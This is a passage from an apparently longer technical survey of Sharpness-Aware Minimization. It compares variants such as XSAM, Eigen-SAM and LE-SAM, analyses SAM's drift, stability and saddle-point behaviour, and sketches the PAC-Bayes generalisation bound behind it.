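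But when the ascent gradient came from a different mini-batch, all of SAM's benefit disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM works by finding a point where the loss over the whole training set is high, because a different batch of the same size estimates the gradient of that loss equally well. SAM's benefit seems to depend on the perturbation raising the loss on some of the same examples that then determine the update, and a rough estimate of the direction is enough for that.

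### Does a better search make the radius too large?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a more accurate maximiser makes the same ρ effectively too large. Near a minimum, the worst rise in loss is about ½ρ²λ_max. If one step finds only a quarter of that rise, an exact search finds the same amount at half the radius. A search that finds four times the rise should therefore halve the best ρ, as happened on CIFAR-10.

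This explains why a more accurate maximisation can give worse models when ρ isn't retuned, but not why it gives no advantage when ρ is retuned. If SAM works because it lowers the worst nearby loss, a method that finds this loss more accurately should do better at its own best ρ, and it didn't.

They offer the same explanation for the experiment with the Jacobian term, where it fits less well. Restoring that term changes how SAM differentiates the one-step loss but leaves the perturbation unchanged, so the search is no more accurate.

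### Where the ascent-point gradient points

*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* examines why SAM takes the gradient at the ascent point but applies it at w. It argues that, from w, this gradient points more directly towards the worst nearby point than g does.

The loss L = ½(10x² + y²) at (0.1, 1) illustrates the paper's proposition, which concerns losses with positive curvature in every direction. At this point, g has direction (0.71, 0.71) and the ascent-point gradient has direction (0.85, 0.53). Along the ascent-point gradient, the slope is slightly lower than along g (1.38 against 1.41), but the curvature is higher (7.5 against 5.5). The curvature part of the rise grows with the square of the distance, so beyond a distance of 0.036 the loss rises more along the ascent-point gradient. At a distance of 0.1, a step in that direction achieves 99.9% of the largest possible rise, against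 96% for a step along g.

Real networks don't meet the conditions, since many of their curvatures are near zero and some are negative. The loss would also have to stay quadratic out to the distance where it becomes higher along the ascent-point gradient. Even so, in the paper's measurements during training, the loss at larger distances was higher along the ascent-point gradient, although the size of the advantage varied a lot.

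The paper's method, XSAM (explicit SAM), therefore estimates the direction of the worst point and moves the opposite way. By Danskin's theorem, this is the downhill direction of the exact objective when there is a single worst point on the edge of the ball. Searching all directions is impossible, so it searches a plane:

1. Let v₀ be the unit vector from w to the ascent point, and v₁ the unit vector along the gradient there. Let ψ be the angle between them.
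2. Define a family of directions that turns from v₀ towards v₁ and beyond:

   v(α) = [sin((1 − α)ψ) v₀ + sin(αψ) v₁] / sin ψ

3. Compute the loss at w + ρ_m v(α) for 20 to 40 values of α, usually between 0 and 2 or 4, and keep the α with the highest loss. The search distance ρ_m is a new setting.
4. Update w by −η times v(α), scaled to the length of the ascent-point gradient.

With one ascent step, α = 0 gives the direction of g and α = 1 gives SAM's direction. On the bowl, with a search distance of 0.1, the best α is about 1.2. The best α changes slowly during training, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch and takes at most about 2.5% more computation than SAM.

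XSAM beat SAM in all nine combinations of three networks and three image datasets, averaged over five runs. The gains ranged from 0.15 to 0.42 percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and from 0.50 to 1.01 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gain was 0.18 points. The gains are consistent but small, and XSAM had an extra setting to tune. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet-121, the older ASAM did just as well (83.99% against 83.96%).

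The same account could explain why extra ascent steps don't help. Each step bends the path, so the final gradient may point uphill from where the path ends without pointing from w towards the worst region. The paper illustrates this on a made-up function of two variables. The effect needs curvature that changes along the path, so it doesn't occur on the bowl, where splitting the radius into two steps increases the share of the worst rise from 96% to 98% and the final gradient points slightly closer to the worst point.

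The evidence from real networks is mixed. The next table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the best single-step radius divided evenly between the steps. The method in the middle row, from *Exploring the Effect of Multi-Step Ascent in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) by Hoki Kim and colleagues, adds up the gradients from all the ascent points instead of using only the last.

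| Update | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 80.93% | 80.91% | 80.65% |
| Sum of ascent-point gradients | 80.93% | 81.18% | 81.01% |
| XSAM | 81.27% | 81.44% | 81.37% |

SAM's decline at four steps is about the size of the variation between runs (±0.26). Adding up the gradients helped a little here, but the same method did slightly worse than single-step SAM on DenseNet-121.

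With three steps of length 0.12, which total more than twice the best single-step radius, SAM's accuracy fell to 79.72%, while summing the gradients gave 80.93% and XSAM gave 81.29%. All three took the same kind of path uphill, so the length of the path can't fully explain SAM's lower accuracy. The average best α in that setting was only 0.41, so the worst point found was closer to the line from w to the final ascent point than to the direction of the final gradient. With a single step, the average was 1.15 for length 0.2 and 0.92 for length 0.3, so SAM's ordinary direction was already close to the best one in the plane.

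The results also suggest that a better search doesn't need a smaller radius. In eight of the nine main settings, the search distance chosen for XSAM was larger than SAM's ρ, and in the ninth it was equal. But that distance affects only the direction of XSAM's update, so it isn't strictly comparable to ρ.

### Turning the perturbation towards the steepest direction

Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also change the direction, but of the perturbation instead of the update. Their starting point is a longer expansion of SAM's gradient. With ĝ for the direction of g, the first terms are g and ρHĝ, the second of which penalises the gradient norm. The next term is

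½ρ² ∇(ĝᵀHĝ), with ĝ held fixed

This is the direction in which the curvature along ĝ rises fastest, so stepping against it flattens the loss along ĝ. If ĝ is the steepest eigenvector, the term equals ½ρ²∇λ_max, and SAM reduces λ_max directly. Otherwise, SAM still flattens the loss along ĝ but may leave λ_max unchanged.

In a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the perturbation lined up poorly with the steepest eigenvector during training, and SAM did not lower λ_max efficiently. Their method, Eigen-SAM, adds a correction:

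ε = ρ(ĝ + αs v⊥)

Here v is an estimate of the steepest eigenvector, v⊥ is the part of it at right angles to g, and s is 1 or −1, whichever makes v point uphill. The setting α (different from XSAM's α) controls the size of the correction. To estimate v, the method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, so that the steepest direction comes to dominate. It does this five times, rescaling the vector each time. The estimate is updated only once every 100 steps, so the total computation is 2.05 to 2.1 times that of SGD, compared with twice for SAM.

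On the bowl at (0.1, 1), SAM's perturbation is 45° from the steep axis, and the true worst perturbation is 29° from it. Eigen-SAM with α = 0.2, the best value in a test on CIFAR-100, gives an angle of 37°, about halfway between the two. It also makes the perturbation about 1% longer than ρ.

Luo and colleagues report gains over SAM of 0.7 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 with three networks, and 0.3 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain remained when they updated the eigenvector only every 1,000 steps, or about every five epochs. Either the eigenvector changes slowly or the gain doesn't depend much on computing it accurately.

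They also tested the parts of SAM's update separately, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In one test, they stepped downhill by ρ instead of uphill before taking the gradient. This flips the sign of the gradient-norm penalty and leaves the curvature term unchanged, so the method should match SAM if SAM's gain comes only from curvature. It reached 94.4% accuracy, against 95.5% for SAM and 94.8% for SGD. Training with an explicit gradient-norm penalty reached 95.0%. The sign of the penalty therefore matters, but the penalty alone recovers only a small part of SAM's gain. Some of that shortfall may arise because explicit penalties miss curvature in ReLU networks.

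### Fixing the rise in loss instead of the radius

Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the gradient norm. The linear approximation predicts a rise of ρ‖g‖, so the size of the gradient dominates what SAM responds to for most of training, and they regard this as a distraction from curvature. Their method, Loss-Equated SAM (LE-SAM), keeps SAM's direction but chooses the radius at each step so that the predicted rise always equals a fixed budget σ:

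ρ = σ/‖g‖

With σ = 0.35, the value used for a ResNet-18, a gradient of length 7 gives the usual radius of 0.05, and a gradient of length 1 gives 0.35. The radius would grow without limit as the gradient approached zero, so most of the experiments cap it (at 0.4 for the ResNet-18) and shrink the budget to zero late in training.

They argue that the predicted rise is now a constant, that a constant has no gradient, and that only the curvature term is left to minimise. The argument has a gap. The predicted rise gᵀε stays constant only if ε changes along with the weights. The algorithm, like SAM, holds ε fixed when it computes the update, and under that rule the first-order part of the update is

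g + (σ/‖g‖) Hĝ

This is the gradient of L + σ log‖g‖. LE-SAM still penalises the gradient norm, but through its logarithm, so the penalty's effect on the update is weaker than SAM's when the gradient is large and stronger when it is small. Curvature gains some influence when the radius is large, because the curvature term grows as ρ² and the gradient-norm penalty only as ρ.

LE-SAM also makes the linear approximation worse exactly where it was already poor. In SAM, the ratio of the curvature term to the slope term is at most ρλ_max/(2‖g‖), so it grows tenfold when the gradient shrinks tenfold. In LE-SAM, before the cap applies, the ratio grows a hundredfold. If accurate maximisation were what improved models, this method should do worse than SAM. Wang and colleagues' test accuracies, averaged over three runs, show the opposite:

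| Network and dataset | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM | LE-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.31% | 80.17% | 80.52% | 81.51% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.55% | 83.42% | 83.54% | 84.91% |
| PyramidNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 81.88% | 84.46% | 84.53% | 85.91% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.02% | 76.70% | 76.94% | 77.41% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.81% | 78.54% | 78.96% | 79.31% |

On CIFAR-100, LE-SAM's gains over SAM are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, well beyond the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 they are at most 0.33 points. Using each method only for the last 40 of 200 epochs reduced accuracy much more for LE-SAM than for SAM, so LE-SAM seems to help early in training, when SAM adds little.

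Some of LE-SAM's advantage may come from tuning. The paper gives a weight decay of 0.0005 for its CIFAR experiments but lists 0.001 for LE-SAM on ResNet-18 and WideResNet, and it isn't clear which value the other methods used. Weight decay can't explain the PyramidNet result, where LE-SAM used 0.0005 and gained just as much. That run also used neither the cap nor the shrinking budget, so it is the best evidence that the radius rule itself helps.

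The Eigen-SAM column is a useful check on another group's method. Its gain over SAM on CIFAR-100 is only 0.07 to 0.35 points here, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Rival methods often get less careful tuning than a paper's own, which could account for some of the difference. But the original experiments also used an unusually small weight decay of 0.00005, and their SGD baseline for the ResNet-18 was 74.6%, nearly four points lower than here. A method that prevents overfitting can help more when the rest of the training recipe does little to prevent it.

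The experiments give little reason to spend more computation on a better search. Ten ascent steps found a nearby point with higher loss but did not give better models after retuning, searching on a fifth of the batch did not make the models worse, and LE-SAM gave better models while making the linear approximation less accurate. XSAM is the strongest evidence for a more accurate search, but it improves the direction of the update with almost no extra computation, and its gains on CIFAR are a few tenths of a point. SAM's benefit must therefore depend on more than how closely it follows its stated objective, and the obvious thing to examine is how its update moves the weights.

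## What kind of minimum does the practical update lead to?

SAM usually ends at a flatter minimum than SGD. When η and ρ are small and every step uses the full training set, Wen and colleagues prove that SAM slowly lowers λ_max, the curvature in the steepest direction. With one example per step, it lowers the sum of the curvatures instead. In real training, the curvature seems to fall faster than this slow drift alone would cause, probably because SAM also makes sharp minima unstable.

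### Three kinds of sharpness

There are three ways to measure how much the loss rises at distance ρ from the weights, and each plays a different role in SAM:

- Worst-direction sharpness is the largest rise in any direction. The SAM objective contains this one.
- Ascent-direction sharpness is the rise at the ascent point, a distance ρ along the gradient. The one-step loss contains this one.
- Average-direction sharpness is the average rise over random directions. The generalisation bound rests on it.

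Close to a minimum, worst-direction sharpness is about ½ρ²λ_max, by the quadratic approximation. A random direction has, on average, 1/k of its squared length along each of the k eigenvectors, so average-direction sharpness is about

ρ²/(2k) × trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Near a minimum, an optimiser can lower ascent-direction sharpness just by turning the gradient towards a flatter direction, as on the bowl. But at a small displacement δ from the minimum, the gradient is about Hδ, which has no component in any completely flat direction. The lowest value that ascent-direction sharpness can reach is therefore about ½ρ² times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H.

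The three measures can rank the same minima differently. Suppose a network has three weights, and each of its minima has one flat direction and two curved ones. With ρ = 0.1 the sharpness values are:

| Non-zero eigenvalues | Worst-direction | Ascent-direction (lowest nearby) | Average-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0175 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0183 |
| 7 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0150 |

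Worst-direction sharpness is lowest in the second row, ascent-direction sharpness in the first and average-direction sharpness in the third.

These preferences matter only if training brings the objective very close to its lowest value. Sharpness at a minimum is of order ρ², which is 0.0025 when ρ = 0.05. If training stops while the objective is further than that above its lowest value, the optimiser could be near any of the minima.

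### A quick descent and a slow drift

SAM's update is not the exact gradient of any of these objectives, so knowing what they favour doesn't tell us where SAM goes. Wen and colleagues therefore followed the weights themselves. With full-batch gradients, they found two phases:

1. The weights move almost as they would under gradient descent, until they are within a distance of order ηρ of the surface of minima. This takes about ln(1/ρ)/η steps.
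2. The weights then drift along the surface in the direction that lowers λ_max fastest. A substantial change takes about 1/(ηρ²) steps.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, these formulas give about 30 and 4,000 steps, ignoring constants that depend on the network.

A loss with two weights shows where the drift comes from:

L = ½x²y²

Every point (0, y) is a minimum, and the curvature across the valley there is y², so the valley gets flatter towards y = 0. With y = 3, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, SAM bounces from side to side about 0.029 from the valley floor (the next subsection explains why). Its ascent step then moves another 0.1 up the valley wall, to x ≈ ±0.129, where the slope in the y direction is x²y ≈ 0.05. Each step therefore lowers y by about 0.0025. These small moves add up because the slope depends on x² and so has the same sign on both walls. Gradient descent settles at x = 0 and stops moving,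 because the slope in the y direction is zero there.

For a general loss, the push along the floor comes from the curvature term in the expansion of SAM's gradient, because the other two terms, g and ρHĝ, point across the valley. When ĝ is the steepest eigenvector, the curvature term is ½ρ²∇λ_max, so each step moves the weights along the floor by

−½ηρ² × (the part of ∇λ_max that lies along the floor)

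This explains the 1/(ηρ²) steps. In the example the formula gives 0.0015 per step rather than 0.0025, because it treats the bouncing distance as negligible compared with ρ.

The proof assumes that the loss has four continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. It also assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface, as Cooper's result suggests they usually do, with non-zero curvature in every direction that leaves it. Cross-entropy loss has no such surface when the network fits every label, because the loss never quite reaches zero. Finally, the largest eigenvalue must stay strictly above the next one.

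Finally, the theorem requires both η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η to be small. With ρ = 0.05, ρ/η is 0.5 at a learning rate η of 0.1 and 5 once the learning rate has decayed to 0.01. So the theorem describes an idealised version of SAM, and practice departs from it most in late training.

### Why the gradient turns towards the steepest direction

The drift lowers λ_max only because the gradient lines up with the steepest eigenvector. On a quadratic loss, each SAM step multiplies the part of the gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

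1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖g‖

When the gradient is long, the last term is negligible and every part shrinks, as in gradient descent. When the gradient is short, the last term dominates. It makes the multiplier negative, so the weights jump to the other side of the minimum, and it is largest in the steepest direction because it grows with λ². Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show that the part along an eigenvector grows whenever the gradient is shorter than

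ηρλ²/(2 − ηλ)

and shrinks whenever it is longer. This threshold is highest for λ_max. Once the gradient has shrunk to that length, the steepest part stops shrinking while all the others continue to fade. What remains is a bounce back and forth along the steepest eigenvector, at a distance from the minimum of

ηρλ_max/(2 − ηλ_max)

This is the formula that Adly and Le's one-dimensional example gave, now with λ_max as the curvature. For the bowl L = ½(10x² + y²) with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the distance is 0.05/1.5 ≈ 0.033. Starting from (0.01, 0.1), where the gradient makes an angle of 45° with the steep axis, SAM moves as follows:

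| Step | x | y | Angle between gradient and steep axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 45° |
| 1 | −0.030 | 0.091 | 17° |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 15° |
| 5 | −0.032 | 0.070 | 12° |
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.6° |

Wen and colleagues prove this limit for almost every starting point when ηλ_max is below 1. Bartlett and colleagues prove it for ηλ_max below ½ and also bound the number of steps it takes.

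Bartlett and colleagues' proof relies on a neat change of variable. If you flip the sign of the weights at every other step, the bouncing disappears and SAM turns into gradient descent on a different function. In one dimension that function is

(2 − ηλ)u²/(2ηρ) − λ|u|

where u is the weight with its sign flipped at alternate steps. The function has a peak at u = 0 and two equally deep valleys, at exactly the bouncing distance on either side. In higher dimensions, bouncing along any other eigenvector is also a balance point, but an unstable one.

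SAM therefore doesn't reach the minimum of its own objective here. The worst nearby loss on the bowl is lowest at (0, 0), and SAM ends up 0.033 away from that point. The bouncing does, however, keep the gradient aligned with the steepest direction.

The bounce also marks the limit of stability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (2023) works out SAM's equivalent of gradient descent's limit, λ_max < 2/η. On a quadratic it follows from the multiplier above, which must stay above −1:

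λ + ρλ²/‖g‖ < 2/η

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20. SAM is stable up to about 12.4 when the gradient has length 1 and about 5.4 when it has length 0.1. SAM's limit falls as the gradient shrinks, and it equals λ_max at the bouncing distance.

### One example at a time

With a batch size of one, each step follows the loss of a single example. If the network has one output and fits that example perfectly, the Hessian of the example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the output gradient. Near the minimum, the loss gradient therefore aligns with that eigenvector automatically, because the loss curves in no other direction.

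Each step therefore tends to reduce that one eigenvalue, which is also the trace of the example's Hessian. Averaged over many steps, this tends to reduce the trace of the full Hessian. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with batch size one behaves this way for small η and ρ. In their four-weight test problem, full-batch SAM found the minimum with the smallest λ_max, SAM with batch size one found the one with the smallest trace, and gradient descent on the one-step loss found the one whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue was lowest.

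This result applies in a narrower setting than the full-batch one. It needs a loss that is lowest when the output equals the label, which is true of squared error but not of cross-entropy. For a classifier with ten outputs, the Hessian of the loss on a single example can have several non-zero eigenvalues, so alignment would no longer be automatic.

The theorems also don't cover ordinary mini-batches. If two batches have different steepest directions, no set of weights can align both gradients. Practical SAM uses batches between one example and the full set, so it probably lowers some mixture of λ_max and the trace, but nobody has proved which mixture.

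### Why SAM need not settle at a minimum

Because its perturbation never shrinks, SAM can go on bouncing instead of settling. Adly and Le give a simple account of how far it is certain to get. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is larger than β in size and η is at most 1/β, then each step satisfies

new loss ≤ old loss − ½η(‖g‖² − β²ρ²)

The ascent step can change the gradient by at most βρ. SAM's update lowers the loss as long as the gradient is longer than βρ, but the inequality allows the loss to rise when the gradient is shorter.

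For the bowl with β = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this floor is a gradient of length 1. At η = 0.05, SAM bounces between points where the gradient has length 0.33, so it can get closer to the minimum than the guarantee ensures.

Adly and Le also tested weaker normalisation, which divides by ‖g‖ raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The floor becomes (βρ)^(1/α), so with βρ = 0.1 it falls from 0.1 at α = 1 to 0.01 at α = ½. On Rosenbrock's function, a curved valley used as a standard test for optimisers, gradient descent reached a gradient norm of 10⁻⁸ after about 87,000 gradient computations, while SAM was still at 0.003 after 800,000.

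Si and Yun show that SAM can also stop at a point that is not a minimum. When the loss curves upward in every direction, full-batch SAM still approaches the minimum if longer runs use a lower learning rate. The gap between the loss and its minimum value then shrinks as 1/T² over T steps, whereas with gradient descent it shrinks exponentially.

On a sine-wave loss, SAM can stop partway up a slope. In one example, neighbouring minima are 1.2ρ apart. From a point 0.2ρ uphill of one minimum, the ascent step of length ρ passes over the peak and lands exactly on the next minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the update is zero too. If SAM drifts a little to either side of that point, the update brings it back.

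Mini-batches create similar traps even when the average loss is a simple quadratic. Si and Yun built an example from two kinds of batch. Two thirds of the batches have a loss that peaks at 1.17ρ, and the rest have a loss with a minimum at 0.47ρ. The average loss is proportional to x², with its minimum at 0.

SGD would move a weight near the peak away from it, but SAM's ascent step crosses the peak, and the slope on the far side pushes the weight back towards the top. The other batches make the weight bounce around 0.47ρ. If the weight starts between ρ/6 and 13ρ/6, it never leaves that interval and so never reaches 0. In a variant for losses with flat stretches, the weights can get stuck at an arbitrarily high loss, however small ρ is.

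These worst-case examples were built to make SAM fail, and they need a loss whose shape changes over distances close to ρ. Nobody has shown that such cases occur in trained networks, but the examples do rule out any general proof that SAM with a constant ρ reaches a minimum.

### What dividing by the gradient norm changes

The simpler method that skips the division by ‖g‖ is less stable than SAM, and Dai and colleagues work out by how much.

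Without the division, each step on a quadratic multiplies the gradient along an eigenvector by 1 − η(λ + ρλ²) however short or long the gradient is. The method therefore diverges once η exceeds

2/(λ_max + ρλ_max²)

Without the division by the gradient norm, SAM's learning-rate limit is 0.1 for λ_max = 10 and ρ = 0.1, half of gradient descent's 0.2. For λ_max = 200 and ρ = 0.05 it is about 0.0009, one eleventh of gradient descent's. With the division, SAM's weights may bounce, but they stay bounded on a loss with positive curvature everywhere whenever gradient descent would converge at the same learning rate. For the bowl at η = 0.05, Dai and colleagues' theorem caps the final loss at 0.167, and the bounce has a loss of only 0.006.

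The simpler method also stops drifting once its perturbation has shrunk away. Dai and colleagues compare the end points on losses that depend only on the product xy, such as the valley above, but that grow no faster than a straight line far from the minimum. Starting high up the y-axis with a large learning rate, the three methods stop at about:

| Method | Where it stops on the y-axis | y for η = 0.4, ρ = 0.1 |
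|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | y² = 2/η | 2.2 |
| SAM without the division | (1 + ρy²)y² = 2/η | 1.9 |
| SAM | near the origin | about 0 |

The drift also appears in a real network. Dai and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training left the test accuracy at 48%. SAM's test accuracy kept rising while its training accuracy stayed at 100%, so it was moving between solutions that fit the training data equally well. The version without division stayed at the starting minimum when ρ was small and stopped fitting the training data perfectly when ρ was larger. SAM showed the same pattern when it started from a minimum that full-batch gradient descent had found.

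Drift can't be the only reason SAM improves test accuracy, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without dividing by the gradient norm and got similar accuracy, even though SAM hardly drifts without the division.

### How flat are the trained networks?

Direct measurements also show that SAM lowers λ_max. Foret and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation, and found a λ_max of about 24 at the end of standard training and 1.0 with SAM. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Deng and Pang, 2026) reports 290.5 with SGD and 166.6 with SAM for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a reduction of 43%. The absolute values aren't comparable between papers, because they depend on the architecture and the scale of the weights.

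Deng and Pang also checked whether a larger radius gives a flatter minimum. They trained 900 networks across two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. For each of the 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, they computed the rank correlation between ρ and λ_max over the 18 networks. It was negative in all 50 cases and statistically significant in 49, and for the ResNet-18 it ranged from −0.68 to −0.99. SAM's radius clearly controls the curvature of the solution, at least on these networks. However, test accuracy got worse at the largest radii while λ_max continued to fall.

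### Leaving sharp minima late in training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that a few epochs of SAM at the end of training are enough, although the slow drift would suggest that it needs a long time near the minimum. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 175 epochs and then with SAM for 25, and got nearly the same test error as with SAM for all 200. Using SAM for only the last one to five epochs also came close, and even a short final phase of SAM sharply reduced λ_max. The pattern held for several networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

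The reverse order did not work. Networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of the epochs and then with SGD ended with most of SGD's sharpness and much of its test error, so the later SGD training undid most of SAM's early effect on the curvature.

Five epochs with batches of 128 are about 2,000 steps. The drift takes around 4,000 steps at η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, and 400,000 if the learning rate has decayed to 0.001 by then. Both figures could be far too high because they don't account for how steeply λ_max changes along the floor. Even so, drift alone seems too slow.

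Zhou and colleagues explain the speed by instability instead. A minimum is linearly stable for an optimiser if the expected loss stays bounded when training starts close to it. Mini-batch noise kicks the weights about, and at a sharp minimum the kicks grow from step to step until the weights leave. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, m the batch size and γ a number that measures how much of the noise falls in the curved directions. SGD can stay at a minimum only if

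S ≤ m/(η²γ)

while for SAM the condition is

S × (1 + ρ²γS/m) ≤ m/(η²γ)

The extra factor is always above 1, so SAM cannot settle in some minima where SGD can. The ratio of SAM's upper limit on S to SGD's depends only on ρ/η, because m and γ cancel. The ratio is 62% when ρ = η and 18% when ρ = 5η. With ρ fixed, ρ/η rises as the learning rate decays, which fits the finding that SAM matters most at the end of training.

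Earlier experiments had found that SGD often ends near the highest sharpness at which it is stable. SAM's limit is lower, so switching to it makes the current minimum unstable, and the loss grows exponentially while the weights are near that minimum. Zhou and colleagues argue that the weights still stay in the same valley, because its sides curve less at higher loss and SAM is stable there. The weights then settle at a flatter point.

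They checked this on a trained network by measuring the loss along the straight line between the SGD solution and the solution reached after switching to SAM. The loss had no barrier between the two, and the curvature rose steadily towards the SGD end.

The theory simplifies SAM by using squared error, computing the two gradients on separate batches, and leaving out the division by ‖g‖. Its ρ therefore multiplies the raw gradient and is not a radius. With the division, the effective multiplier is ρ/‖g‖, which grows near a minimum, so real SAM is probably less tolerant of sharp minima than the formula implies.

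Deng and Pang kept the division and derived a ceiling on λ_max itself:

λ_max ≤ (mΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the full-batch gradient. Doubling ρ lowers the ceiling by 21% and doubling η lowers it by 37%. The formula treats Γ as fixed, but the gradient at the end of training itself depends on η, ρ and the curvature, as the bounce on the bowl shows. It is therefore safer to read the formula as a prediction of direction than of size, and the 900 networks support the direction for ρ.

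The results don't support a simple link between a lower ceiling on λ_max and better accuracy. Across all the settings, the part of the formula that depends on m, ρ and η had a rank correlation of about +0.91 with test accuracy, so settings that allowed sharper minima tended to do better. Many of the radii and learning rates tested were probably large enough to damage the fit, but the result shows that forcing λ_max down isn't enough to improve accuracy.

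Which minima are stable also depends on the data. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, analyse SGD, random perturbations and SAM in two-layer ReLU networks. They relate stability to a coherence measure that combines the geometry of the data with how similar the gradients of different examples are. Coherence, as well as curvature, may help explain why the same optimiser favours different solutions on different datasets.

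### Saddle points

SAM's tendency to cross a peak and be pushed back can also hold it at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study the version without the division. If a saddle has one downward-curving direction, with eigenvalue λ₁ < 0, they prove that it attracts the weights whenever

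ρ > −1/λ₁

The loss x² − y² has Hessian eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the threshold is ρ = 0.5. Starting from (−3, −0.01), gradient descent moves away from the saddle at (0, 0), while SAM with ρ = 1 converges to it.

At ρ = 0.05, this theorem would need a downward curvature stronger than −20. Dividing by ‖g‖ makes it easier for a saddle to trap the weights. The multiplier 1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖g‖ then pulls the weights towards the saddle along the downward direction wherever the gradient norm is below ρ|λ₁|, which is always the case close to a saddle. The weights can still escape if bouncing in the steep upward directions keeps the gradient large enough.

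Mini-batch noise also helps the weights escape saddle points, but Kim and colleagues show that SAM escapes them more slowly than SGD does. They recommend more momentum and larger batches to counter this. However, Deng and Pang's upper bound on λ_max rises with batch size, so larger batches allow sharper minima.

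## What does the generalisation bound say, and how is it proved?

Foret and colleagues based the SAM objective on a theorem. Under two conditions, the population loss is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that depends mainly on the number and size of the weights. The proof starts from an inequality about randomly perturbed weights and, near the end, replaces the random perturbation with the worst one. For the wide ResNet in their main experiments, the added term is more than 20 times the largest loss the theorem allows, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that network.

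### The theorem

The informal version is short. For any ρ > 0, with high probability over the choice of training set,

L_pop(w) ≤ [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ] + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

Here L_pop is the population loss, the bracketed term is the SAM objective, and h is an increasing function of ‖w‖²/ρ². The probability is over the random draw of the training set. Occasionally a training set represents the data distribution so poorly that the inequality fails.

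The appendix to the paper gives h in full. Let δ be the chance of failure that we are willing to accept, such as 0.05. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds with h equal to

√( [ k ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n / k))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + 8 ln(6n + 3k) ] / (n − 1) )

We can call this the complexity term. The factor (1 + √(ln n / k))² is almost exactly 1 for a large network. The two logarithms after it are small, and the theorem's statement shortens the last one to Õ(1), which stands for slowly growing terms. The complexity term therefore depends almost entirely on k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) divided by the number of training examples. It falls with more data and rises with more weights or a longer weight vector.

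The theorem needs the loss to lie between 0 and 1. It also needs random noise not to lower the population loss at w:

L_pop(w) ≤ average over ε of L_pop(w + ε)

where ε adds a small independent Gaussian (bell-curve) error to each weight.

### The PAC-Bayes inequality

If someone picks weights without looking at the training data, the training loss is an average over n fresh examples and will probably be close to the population loss. This argument doesn't apply to trained weights, because training picks them for their low loss on those n examples.

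PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compares two probability distributions over weights. We choose the prior P before seeing the data, while the posterior Q can depend on the data in any way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. It is the average of ln(q/p) over weights drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero when Q and P are the same, and it grows as Q puts more probability on weights that are unlikely under P.

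David McAllester published the basic inequality in 1999. In the form that Foret and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[L_pop] ≤ E_Q[L] + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) )

where E_Q means the average over weights drawn from Q. The proof takes four steps:

1. Fix some weights in advance and let Δ be their population loss minus their training loss, or 0 if that is negative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance that Δ is at least x below e^(−2nx²). It follows that the average of e^(2(n−1)Δ²) over training sets is at most 1 + ∫ 4(n − 1)x e^(−2x²) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity. This equals n.
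2. Now draw the weights from P. The average is still at most n, because P doesn't depend on the data. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the average of e^(2(n−1)Δ²) over P is at most n/δ.
3. For any function f and any Q, E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]. Setting f = 2(n − 1)Δ² gives 2(n − 1)E_Q[Δ²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ).
4. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Dividing by 2(n − 1) and taking the square root gives the result.

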